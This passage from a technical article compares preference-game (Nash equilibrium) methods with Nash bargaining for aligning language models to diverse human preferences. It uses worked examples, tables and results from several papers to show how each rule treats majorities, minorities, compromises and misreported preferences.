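No response scores above 1, so bargaining always returns C.

If C is worth only 0.3, try the 60–40 lottery between A and B, which gives the groups utilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

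- A scores 0.6 × 1/0.6 = 1.
- B scores 0.4 × 1/0.4 = 1.
- C scores 0.6 × 0.3/0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.6.

This lottery passes too, so bargaining does not select the compromise. An even coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5 to everyone, so everyone would prefer it to a compromise worth 0.3.

| Value of C to everyone | Preference game | Bargaining among individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A always | A 60%, B 40% |
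| 0.55 | A always | A 11%, C 89% |
| 0.8 | A always | C always |

Bargaining leaves C out when C is worth less than 0.5 and always returns C when it is worth 0.6 or more. If the two groups are equal parties, bargaining returns C when C is worth more than 0.5 and an even lottery between A and B when C is worth less.

The pairwise data are the same in every row of the table, so no method that uses only those data could return C in one row but not in another. This assumes that people always choose the response they value more. If they instead choose with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry model with these utilities as rewards, A wins 57% of the votes against C when C is worth 0.3, but only 45% when C is worth 0.8. At 0.8, C beats both of the other responses and the game returns it. Partly random choices can therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel.

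Not every response with support in both camps is a good compromise. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, each of five people either likes a response or doesn't. Two people like *a* and the other three like *d*. Two further responses, *b* and *c*, each have one supporter in each camp. The Nash rule gives *a* a probability of 2/5 and *d* a probability of 3/5. Under this lottery *b* scores

$$\frac15\Big(\frac{1}{2/5}+\frac{1}{3/5}\Big) = 0.83,$$

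and so does *c*, which is why neither gets any probability. If people who are indifferent between two responses split their votes evenly, *d* beats each of the others with 60%. The preference game would therefore always return *d*.

### Case 3: a cycle among unequal groups

Suppose 45% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Adding up the groups gives three majorities:

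- A beats B with 45 + 25 = 70%.
- B beats C with 45 + 30 = 75%.
- C beats A with 30 + 25 = 55%.

There is no Condorcet winner. Let the equilibrium policy give the responses probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. If it uses all three, each must win exactly half the time against it. Subtracting ½ from the win rates of A and B gives

$$0.2b - 0.05c = 0, \qquad -0.2a + 0.25c = 0.$$

The first equation gives *c* = 4*b* and the second gives *a* = 1.25*c* = 5*b*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). As a check, C's win rate against this lottery is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

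C has the fewest first-choice supporters but gets 40% of the probability, while B gets only 10%. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C's share is large because A beats B by 40 points, and B's is small because C beats A by only 10.

For bargaining, suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice *s* and a third choice 0. If *s* is close to zero, the groups' utilities are almost exactly *a*, *b* and *c*, so the three responses score about 0.45/*a*, 0.30/*b* and 0.25/*c*. All three scores must equal 1, so the solution approaches the group sizes, (0.45, 0.30, 0.25).

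For larger values of *s*, each response's score also includes the group that ranks it second:

$$\frac{0.45}{U_1}+\frac{0.25s}{U_3}=1,\qquad \frac{0.45s}{U_1}+\frac{0.30}{U_2}=1,\qquad \frac{0.30s}{U_2}+\frac{0.25}{U_3}=1.$$

These equations hold when each group's utility is its share of the population times 1 + *s*. At *s* = 0.5, for example, the utilities are 0.675, 0.45 and 0.375. The probabilities then follow from

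$$a+0.5b=0.675,\qquad b+0.5c=0.45,\qquad c+0.5a=0.375.$$

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, second choice worth almost nothing | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Bargaining, second choice worth 0.1 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Bargaining, second choice worth 0.5 | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| Bargaining, second choice worth 0.9 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| Preference game, any of these values | 50% | 10% | 40% |

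As second choices become more valuable, the bargaining results for both B and C move further from the game's results. The largest group ranks B second and C last, so B gains and C loses.

If the three groups are the same size, both rules give each response a probability of one third, regardless of how much second choices are worth. This symmetric cycle is a popular example in papers on preference games, and makes the equilibrium appear to assign probability in proportion to support. If the groups differ in size but the developer counts them as equal parties, bargaining still gives each response one third when second choices are worth almost nothing.

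Munos and colleagues illustrate the diversity of human preferences with an example that shows the same mismatch once the groups are clearly unequal. Each of their three types of people cares about only one pair of responses. The first prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$. Suppose the first type makes up 23% of the population and the other two 38% each. By their formula, the equilibrium gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 38% each and $y_3$ 23%. The smallest type's preferred response, $y_2$, therefore gets a larger share than $y_3$, which a larger type prefers.

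#### Recovering group sizes from votes

Kim and colleagues propose a method that aims for proportionality using only pairwise data. It gives each response a probability in proportion to its lowest win rate against any other response. In the unequal cycle, the lowest win rates are 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C, so the method returns exactly the group sizes. In case 1 it returns 60–40.

The method does less well in case 2. The lowest win rates there are 60% for A and 40% each for B and C, so the method gives them 43%, 29% and 29%. C gets 29% even though nobody ranks it first, and its share is the same whether it is worth 0.3 or 0.8. The shares have to be cautious because a different population could have cast the same votes. Suppose 20% of people rank the responses A, C, B, 40% rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them C, B, A. A still beats B and C, and C still beats B, all with 60%, but now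 40% of people rank C first and nobody ranks B first. If second choices were worth almost nothing, bargaining among these individuals would give A 60% and C 40%.

### Case 4: two opposed halves

Zhong and colleagues use a population with two equal parties to explain why party labels matter.

| Party | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The halves have opposite preferences, so every pairwise vote is tied. Any policy wins half the time against any other, so every policy is an equilibrium. Brandl and colleagues note that this happens in any electorate split into two equal halves with completely opposed preferences.

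The game therefore does not favour the compromise B over a policy that always answers A and leaves the second half with nothing. In practice something else will break the tie. With a limited sample of votes, A may come out slightly ahead of both others by chance, and the equilibrium of the estimated game is then to answer A every time. With a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the only equilibrium is the reference policy itself, because all responses have the same win rate, so training on these preferences would leave the model unchanged.

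Among single responses, Nash welfare picks B. The product of the two utilities is 1 × 0 = 0 for A, ½ × ½ = ¼ for B and 0 × 1 = 0 for C.

If lotteries are allowed, B has to share first place. For probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the parties' utilities are

$$U_1 = a + \tfrac12 b, \qquad U_2 = c + \tfrac12 b.$$

The two parties' expected utilities always add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are ½, which happens whenever *a* = *c*. An even mix of A and C therefore ties with B, as does any other lottery that gives A and C equal probability. The tie depends on B being worth exactly half as much as a first choice. B would win if it were worth 0.6 to both parties, and the even mix of A and C would win if B were worth 0.4.

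The tied policies would look different to users. Every answer from B is worth ½ to everyone, while each answer from the mix pleases one half of the population and is worthless to the other. The Nash rule ranks the policies equally because it multiplies average utilities, and each party's average is ½ under both. A developer who cares about individual answers as well as averages needs a reason beyond the Nash rule to choose B.

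Total utility is 1 under every policy, so utilitarian welfare would not help choose between them or even rule out always answering A.

### Case 5: a penalty that looks like proportionality

Return to the 60–40 population and add a penalty of strength τ to the game, with a reference policy that answers A and B equally often. Let the equilibrium policy π answer A with probability *p*. The win rates of the two responses against it are

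$$P(A \succ \pi) = 0.5p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.1p,$$
$$P(B \succ \pi) = 0.4p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.1p.$$

The difference is 0.1 for every *p*. At the regularised equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$. The reference policy μ gives A and B the same probability, so the odds of A are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{0.1/\tau}.$$

The policy answers A 52% of the time when τ is 1, 73% when τ is 0.1, and more than 99.99% when τ is 0.01. A 60–40 policy has odds of 1.5, which requires τ = 0.1/log 1.5 ≈ 0.247. The game then returns the same policy as bargaining among individuals.

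The match comes from the penalty. If we keep τ fixed and change the size of the majority, the two rules come apart.

| Share of people who want A | Bargaining among individuals | Game with τ = 0.247 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A 60% | A 60% |
| 70% | A 70% | A 69% |
| 90% | A 90% | A 83% |
| 100% | A 100% | A 88% |

In the last row, everyone wants A, but the game's equilibrium policy still answers B 12% of the time because the reference policy answers B half the time. The first two rows are close enough to proportional that a developer who tested only mild disagreements could conclude that the method itself is proportional.

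Changing the reference policy also makes the two results differ. If the reference policy answers A only 20% of the time, the trained policy's odds of A are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so it answers A 27% of the time. The bargaining solution stays at 60% because it does not involve a reference policy.

The rules also differ when the compromise from case 2, C, is added. With τ at 0.247 and a uniform reference policy over the three responses, the game returns about 43% A, 25% B and 32% C whether C is worth 0.3 or 0.8. Bargaining never returns C at 0.3 and always returns it at 0.8.

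### All the answers

In the table, "individuals" means each person is a party, and "groups" means each group is a party with equal weight. Second choices in case 3 are worth almost nothing.

| Case | Preference game | Bargaining: individuals | Bargaining: groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 60% want A, 40% want B | A always | A 60%, B 40% | A 50%, B 50% |
| 2. Compromise C worth 0.8 | A always | C always | C always |
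| 2. Compromise C worth 0.3 | A always | A 60%, B 40% | A 50%, B 50% |
| 3. Cycle, groups of 45%, 30% and 25% | A 50%, B 10%, C 40% | A 45%, B 30%, C 25% | One third each |
| 3. Cycle, groups of equal size | One third each | One third each | One third each |
| 4. Opposed halves, single responses only | A, B or C | B | B |
| 4. Opposed halves, lotteries allowed | Any policy | Any policy with A and C equally likely | Any policy with A and C equally likely |
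| 5. Case 1 with a penalty in the game, τ ≈ 0.247 | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% | A 50%, B 50% |

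## What each rule guarantees to majorities and minorities

### What a majority can count on

The equilibrium of the preference game without a penalty is a maximal lottery, the outcome of a voting rule from the 1960s. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove this for language models, so known results about the voting rule apply to any policy that reaches the equilibrium. Their proof also covers people who are indifferent between two responses, provided they choose at random when asked, because on average they then add half a vote to each side and leave the margin unchanged.

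The Nash equilibrium policy's main guarantee is to majorities. It always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and a response that more than half of people rank first is always a Condorcet winner. RLHF doesn't guarantee this. In one example, three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two. But red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins only six, so RLHF without a penalty always answers red. If green is removed, RLHF switches to blue, although nobody has changed their ranking of red and blue.

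Many prompts have no Condorcet winner. A request to summarise the French Revolution has many good answers, and probably none beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore point to the Smith set, the smallest set of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. A maximal lottery never gives any probability to a response outside this set, because a lottery that did would lose to the maximal lottery over the set alone.

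Exact duplicates don't affect the outcome either. If developers add a copy of response A, the two copies share A's probability and the other responses keep theirs. But Halpern and colleagues note that a near-duplicate can change the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose A and B tie, so any mix of the two is an equilibrium. If developers then add a reworded A that beats both by a single vote, it gets all the probability.

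Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these properties on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by asking for its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each simulated population, then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, Swamy and colleagues' self-play method.

| Simulated population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five prefer blue to red, no green | Blue nearly always | Blue nearly always |
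| The five people above, with green | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| Even cycle | Always one colour, green in the run shown | About 33% each |

The first two rows match the theory. The third is a weaker test, because SPO was trained with a bonus for varied answers, and in an even cycle the most varied policy is also the equilibrium. In an uneven cycle, the two policies would have differed. SPO also took its win rates directly from the dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether a learned preference model would be accurate enough.

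### The case that the game preserves diversity

The equilibrium might seem to protect minorities as well, since it can mix responses. The first argument for this was the near-even cycle from Munos and colleagues. Liu and colleagues generalize it in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*. They prove that if no pair of responses ties, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three.

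They also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. In their model, each annotator builds a ranking from the top down, drawing the next response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. This is called the Luce model. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability that *m* annotators produce a Condorcet winner among *n* responses shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

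$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half of *m*, rounded up. With three annotators, a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times rarer. With an even number of annotators, it becomes about a hundred times rarer. So if the model describes real annotators, a policy trained on the preference game will nearly always mix.

This is doubtful, because the theorem fixes the number of annotators while the number of responses grows. If we instead fix the responses and keep adding annotators, the response with the highest weight eventually becomes the Condorcet winner. A response with twice the weight of another wins two thirds of the votes between them, which will show in a large enough sample. In the Luce model, then, the mixing comes from chance differences between the rankings of a few annotators, not from lasting groups with different values.

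Liu and colleagues' upper bound also depends on the limits on the weights. With three annotators and equal weights, its first term stays above 1 until there are about 10²⁶ responses. Language models can produce that many texts, but most are gibberish and should have tiny weights. If the best response has even ten times the weight of the worst, the term is a million times larger than with equal weights.

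Disagreement doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium mixes responses either. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, three of which form a cycle. The fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes, so the equilibrium always returns it, even though nearly half the population prefers the other response in each contest.

### When support and probability move apart

Even when the policy mixes, a group's support may not make its favourite response more probable. In the three-type example from Munos and colleagues, the first type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ and has no preference in the other pairs. The table varies the size of the first type and splits everyone else equally between the other two types.

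| First type's share of the population | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |

As the first type shrinks, $y_3$, on which that type has no view, loses probability, and $y_2$, which it favours, gains. But $y_1$ and $y_2$ stay equally probable throughout, so the first type's size doesn't affect the balance between them, which is all that type cares about. The policy changes smoothly, as Munos and colleagues say, but it doesn't protect the shrinking type.

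Under maximal lotteries, extra support can reduce a response's probability. A rule is monotone if moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes that response less likely. Kim and colleagues list maximal lotteries as not monotone. For example, if 10% of people switch from ranking three responses B, A, C to ranking them A, B, C, a monotone rule would never make A less likely, but maximal lotteries could.

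| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who rank A, B, C | 30% | 40% |
| People who rank B, C, A | 30% | 30% |
| People who rank C, A, B | 30% | 30% |
| People who rank B, A, C | 10% | 0% |
| Probability of A | 50% | 40% |
| Probability of B | 25% | 20% |
| Probability of C | 25% | 40% |

These people have moved A up to first place, yet its probability falls by ten points. A now beats B by a larger margin, and in a three-way cycle that helps C. If their true ranking is A, B, C, they would do better to claim that they prefer B to A, because that would raise the probability of their first choice and lower that of their last.

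### Proportionality

The 60–40 case in the previous section showed that the game can ignore a large minority, and Kim and colleagues show that it can ignore nearly everyone. Their measure of proportionality, α, is the lowest ratio of a response's probability to the share of people who rank it first. A rule satisfies population-proportional alignment if α is above zero for every population.

The proof that maximal lotteries fail this condition uses a population in which each response has its own group of supporters, and each group is evenly split over the other responses. The groups are the same size except that one is slightly larger and another slightly smaller. With ten responses, for example, the largest group could have 10.1% of the people, the smallest 9.9% and the rest 10% each. The largest group's favourite narrowly beats every other response, so the policy always returns it, and the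 first choices of the other 89.9% of people get no probability.

Such a narrow result is also easy to manipulate. In the same construction with three responses and groups of about 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3%, the policy always returns $y_1$ if everyone votes honestly. But if the third group, which is indifferent between $y_1$ and $y_2$, claims always to prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, it creates a cycle. The policy then returns the third group's favourite, $y_3$, about 94% of the time. That figure approaches 100% as the initial lead shrinks to zero.

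No rule can always return the Condorcet winner and also satisfy proportional alignment, because giving one response all the probability leaves none for the responses other people rank first. Kim and colleagues' method favours proportionality by setting each response's probability in proportion to its lowest win rate against any other response. An extra setting trades away some of that proportionality by shifting probability towards the responses whose lowest win rates are highest. At the extreme, the policy returns the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

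The lowest win rates also set a minimum for how proportional the result must be, since α is at least 1 divided by their sum. In case 2, the win rates are 60%, 40% and 40%, so α is at least 0.71 for that dataset. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee an α above 2/*M* for every population, where *M* is the number of responses. A group that makes up a third of the population can't push its favourite above two thirds by misreporting its preferences.

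On the film rankings, the most proportional version of the new method had an α of 0.49 and won 60% of comparisons with a random policy. The least proportional version won 78%, the same as RLHF, but its α was 0. Misreporting raised a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under the preference game and less than 0.1 under an intermediate version of the new method. So the game was fairly hard to manipulate on real rankings, despite the extreme result above.

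Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with their method and, for comparison, with DPO. The table shows the most proportional version of their method, and win rates are against the starting model.

| Test | Kim and colleagues: win rate | Kim and colleagues: α | DPO: win rate | DPO: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours of simulated people | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise in answers | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
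| Style of answers | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The colour test shows the trade-off clearly, but at least one colour got only 9% of its proportional share. Differences in the other two tests are small, except in α for style. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for both of those tests and also classified the answers, which adds noise to α. None of the language-model tests included a method based on the preference game.

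### Average utility from anonymous votes

The game does better on a different goal, high average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short of this goal. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, in the population where this ratio is largest. With a distortion of 2, average utility can be as low as half of what was achievable.

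They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. Its rewards are the person's utilities multiplied by κ, a number that measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. With unlimited data, the distortion of the preference game is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

| κ | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Bound on distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
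|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because the randomness in their choices carries information about how much they care, as in case 2. If everyone always picks the response they value more, the guarantee disappears. Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. The game then always returns A, although B's average utility is about 96 times as high.

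The proof is short. Let *u* be what a person gets from the equilibrium policy's response and *v* what they get from the best policy's. The first response's winning margin, meaning its probability of winning minus its probability of losing, is never more than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,u - \frac{1-e^{-\kappa}}{1+e^{-\kappa}}\,v.$$

The two coefficients are the slopes of the steepest and shallowest straight lines needed to enclose the Bradley–Terry curve. The equilibrium policy does not lose on average to any other policy, including the best one, so its margin averaged over people and responses is at least zero. The average of *v* is therefore at most the average of *u* times the ratio of the coefficients, and that ratio is the bound.

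No method can improve on this bound for every population if each person contributes only one anonymous vote. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which a minority cares intensely about one response. For κ = 4, suppose 9.4% of people value that response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 90.6% value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. Every pairwise vote then ties, so nothing in the data distinguishes that response, even though its average utility is 0.094 and that of each other response is 0.045. With many responses to choose from, a method can only guess and will almost always miss it. The game is optimal here in the sense that other methods do just as badly for this minority.

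RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty, its distortion can reach about κ when κ is large, roughly twice that of the game, and Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit that grows with κ². When the policy must stay near the reference policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ. This can happen if most of the annotators' comparisons include one particular response that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons and is less accurate on the responses that the trained policy will choose between.

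The game's bound still holds under such a restriction, but Halpern and colleagues explain that it then compares the model with the best policy that is no further from the reference policy. A strong penalty can therefore leave a model with low distortion and hardly any improvement, because the benchmark is also close to the reference policy.

#### Average utility within groups

A policy can do well on average for the population but poorly for a group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to groups by letting a policy treat people differently. Its method, GLHF, keeps a separate lottery for each group and answers a user with a weighted mix of the lotteries of all the user's groups. Each training vote updates the lotteries and weights of the voter's groups. Given enough data, the bound above applies to every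 group, even if the groups overlap.

The first test used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people as utilities, with one comparison drawn per person in the training set. One of its six overlapping groups was everyone, and the other five were based on features such as age and expertise. The second test used ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different people. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over repeated runs.

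| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Preference game, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-off group did worse under the preference game than under a random choice. The game raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. The size of the effect partly reflects that Brodkey and colleagues looked for some groups whose tastes differed from the average. GLHF also had an easier task, because it didn't have to find one lottery for everyone. It requires information about each user's groups, both in training and when it answers. GLHF protects groups by searching for a policy that no single lottery can beat by much within any group, rather than by bargaining between them.

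### Fair shares under the Nash product

The Nash product protects groups even when everyone gets the same lottery. Let each of *n* people be a party with a disagreement point of zero. The test from case 2 says that under the Nash solution no response *y* scores above 1:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{u_i(y)}{U_i} \le 1,$$

where $U_i$ is person *i*'s average utility under the solution. Several guarantees follow from this one inequality. Aziz and colleagues prove such guarantees for people who either like a response or don't, and the argument also works for utilities in between.

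A person's term in the sum for their favourite response can't exceed *n*, so $U_i$ is at least 1/*n* of what that response is worth to them. This guarantee is weak in a large population, but it grows when people agree. If *k* people all value the same response at 1, the sum of their $1/U_i$ is at most *n*, so their average utility is at least *k*/*n*. For example, if 40% of people share a favourite, they get at least 40% of its value on average. In case 1 they got exactly 40% under Nash bargaining and nothing under the game.

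A stronger guarantee covers groups whose members want different things. Suppose a group of *k* people, of any size, could leave the agreement and control *k*/*n* of the probability, with the rest going to responses they don't value. They could not make one member better off than under the agreement without making another worse off. If a plan for their share did this, its responses would have an average score above 1, so at least one response would break the inequality. This rule also works for the population on which the maximal lottery failed. If only first choices have value, one group's favourite gets 10.1%, another's gets 9.9%, and those of the other eight groups get 10% each.

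These guarantees concern utility above the disagreement point, so a developer who sets that point very low can satisfy them without ever giving a minority the response it prefers. In the version of case 1 where the less preferred response is worth two thirds, bargaining always returns the majority's choice. The 40% never get the response they prefer, but their utility of 0.67 is still above the guaranteed 0.4.

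Nash bargaining protects minorities by giving majorities some answers they don't want. If 99% of people want one response and 1% want another, and neither group values the other's choice, the minority's response will be given 1% of the time and will be useless to almost everyone.

#### Exaggeration and uneven data

Bargaining also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In case 2, where everyone values the compromise C at 0.8, the outcome is always C if people report their values honestly. But the 60% who prefer A could claim that C is worth only 0.25 to them.

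| Claimed value of C: 60% group | Claimed value of C: 40% group | Outcome | True utility: 60% group | True utility: 40% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | C always | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | A 47%, C 53% | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | A 60%, B 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | A 60%, B 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A moderate exaggeration helps whoever makes it, but a larger one destroys the compromise, as does exaggeration on both sides. One person can't do much alone. Out of 100 people, at least ten of the 60 would have to make the 0.25 claim to change the outcome. When the parties are a few large groups, a single representative could change it.

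Nash bargaining also needs good utility estimates for every party, whereas Nash equilibrium preference learning needs only anonymous votes. Estimation errors matter most for parties with low utility, because the bargaining solution weights each party by the reciprocal of its utility. Estimating a utility of 0.10 as 0.05 doubles a party's weight, while estimating 0.80 as 0.75 raises the weight by only 7%. A small group with few annotators may well have both a low utility and a poor estimate of it.

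### Matching a goal to a rule

| Goal | Rule that fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Return whatever a majority prefers to each alternative | Preference game with little or no penalty | Pairwise votes |
| Protect average utility when only anonymous votes are available | Preference game | Votes that are noisy enough to reflect how much people care |
| Give every user group a good answer of its own | A preference game with groups, such as GLHF | Group membership in training and use |
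| Give each view influence in proportion to its support, and use compromises that people value | Nash product with individuals as parties | Utilities and a defensible disagreement point |
| The same, but with votes only | Method of Kim and colleagues | Pairwise votes; it can't tell a good compromise from a bad one |
| Give named groups equal influence whatever their size | Nash product with groups as equal parties | Party labels and a utility function for each group |

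Other rules suit some goals better than these two. A developer who knows everyone's utilities on a common scale and wants the highest average should maximise that average directly. A developer who cares most about the worst-off group should use the egalitarian rule. If the main worry is that people will lie, random dictatorship is safer than either rule, since nobody can gain by naming a false favourite. But it needs each person's first choice, which pairwise votes don't reveal, and it never returns a compromise that nobody ranks first.

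Neither rule is reliable for factual questions. If 60% of people prefer a popular misconception to the correct answer, Nash equilibrium preference learning always returns the misconception. Nash bargaining between individuals returns it 60% of the time if each of them sees no value in the answer they don't prefer. If 1% of people want instructions for making a weapon and everyone else wants a refusal, proportional bargaining would supply the instructions 1% of the time. Developers can exclude false or dangerous responses before they apply either rule. They also have to decide who represents people whom an answer could harm if no annotator does.

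## Telling which Nash a method uses

People confused the two ideas long before anyone used them to train language models. In *Gauthier and Nash*, a 1988 paper on social contract theory, Binmore pointed out that a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, while the Nash bargaining solution picks a pair of payoffs and takes no explicit account of strategy.

Current labels are no more reliable. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists the work of Zhong and colleagues as "Pessimistic Nash Bargaining", among methods that involve no game. This classification fits their reward-based method, but their paper also has a method that computes the equilibrium of a game, so it is safer to classify each objective separately than to give the whole paper one label.

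### Five questions

| Question | Preference game | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the players or parties? | Policies, usually versions of one model | People, groups, tasks or other interests, each with its own utility |
| Do the payoffs add up to a constant? | Yes | No, everyone can gain from an agreement |
| Is there a disagreement point? | No | Yes, though it may be an unstated zero |
| What does the method maximise? | The win rate against the strongest rival | The product of the parties' gains, or the sum of their logarithms |
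| What counts as success? | No rival wins more than half the time | Every party gains, and no feasible outcome has a larger product |

In a codebase, the loss function usually shows most of what you need to tell which Nash a method uses. A preference game needs a judge that compares two responses, and it measures win rates against some version of the model. A bargaining method keeps a separate number for each party and either takes its logarithm or weights the party by the reciprocal of its gain. Nash-MTL code may contain no product or logarithm, only a solver for $G^\top G\,\alpha = 1/\alpha$.

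To classify a method with a max-min objective, one needs to know what the minimum is taken over. If it is taken over rival policies, the method solves a preference game, and if it is taken over parties, the rule is egalitarian. The reward-based method of Zhong and colleagues takes the minimum of a Nash product over plausible reward estimates, so it is a bargaining method with a safeguard against estimation error.

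Some methods also transform the preference probability before using it as a payoff. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the players are interchangeable when the payoff is the probability itself, but usually not after a transformation. Squaring, for example, turns 2/3 and 1/3 into 4/9 and 1/9, which add up to 5/9, while a tie gives two payoffs of 1/4, which add up to 1/2. A developer can still look for the policy with the best worst-case payoff, but equal scores no longer indicate an equilibrium.

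A paper on the preference game may call the solution a von Neumann winner, a minimax winner or a maximal lottery without using the word "Nash". If the game includes a penalty for drift, the solution is also a quantal response equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses that term.

The data a method uses are another clue to which Nash it uses. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) considers a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move the outcome. It proves that no algorithm can find the Nash bargaining solution in every standard problem from this information. Nash-MTL's update depends only on the directions of the gradients, so repeating its steps can't always lead to the Nash bargaining solution of the whole problem.

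If the code is hard to read, it can help to test the method on the population from case 2, in which everyone ranks the compromise C second, and then raise the value of C from 0.3 to 0.8 without changing any votes. A method that uses only votes must return the same policy, while a bargaining method should switch to C.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Players or parties | Constant total? | Disagreement point | Objective | Type |
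|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, INPO | Two policies | Yes | None | Max-min with a penalty | Equilibrium |
| SPO | Two policies | Yes | None | Max-min | Equilibrium |
| SPPO | Two policies | Yes | None | Max-min | Equilibrium |
| DNO | Two policies | Yes | None | Max-min | Equilibrium |
| MPO | Two policies | Yes | None | Series of max-min problems with a moving reference | Equilibrium |
| Optimistic weights | Two policies | Yes | None | Max-min | Equilibrium |
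| MNPO | Several policies | Yes, apart from penalties | None | Each policy's win rate against the others | Equilibrium |
| GLHF | Policies, compared within each user group | Yes | None | Max-min for every group | Equilibrium |
| Zhong and colleagues, with rewards | People or groups | No | Zero utility, set by $C_0$ | Product | Bargaining |
| Zhong and colleagues, with pairwise votes | Two policies | Yes | None | Max-min | Equilibrium |
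| Nash-MTL | Tasks or rewards | No | No update | Product of gains from one step | Bargaining |
| Nash-MTL with learned weights | Tasks | No | No update | Weighted product | Bargaining |
| *S2T-RLHF* | Sentences | No | Zero utility, unstated | Product, then shares in proportion to utility | Bargaining formula |
| Expert merging | Experts | No | Base expert unchanged | Product | Bargaining |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | None | – | None | Probability in proportion to lowest win rate | Neither |
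| Method of Chidambaram and colleagues | Types of annotator | No | None | Smallest possible loss for the worst-off type | Neither |

### Two policies have nothing to bargain over

Suppose a developer tried to treat the two policies in a preference game as bargaining parties. If the first wins with probability *p*, the payoffs are *p* and 1 − *p*. The natural fallback is 1/2 each, because either policy can secure that much without an agreement. The gains are then

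$$p - \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 - p,$$

which always add up to zero. Only *p* = 1/2 leaves neither policy below its fallback, and there the product of the gains is 0. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, makes it part of the definition of a bargaining problem that some feasible outcome is better for both parties than disagreement. Here there is none.

Lowering the fallback doesn't make the bargain useful. If each policy's fallback is zero and *p* is the probability that one beats the other, the product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 1/2. Every policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so two copies of a model that produces gibberish would count as a bargaining solution.

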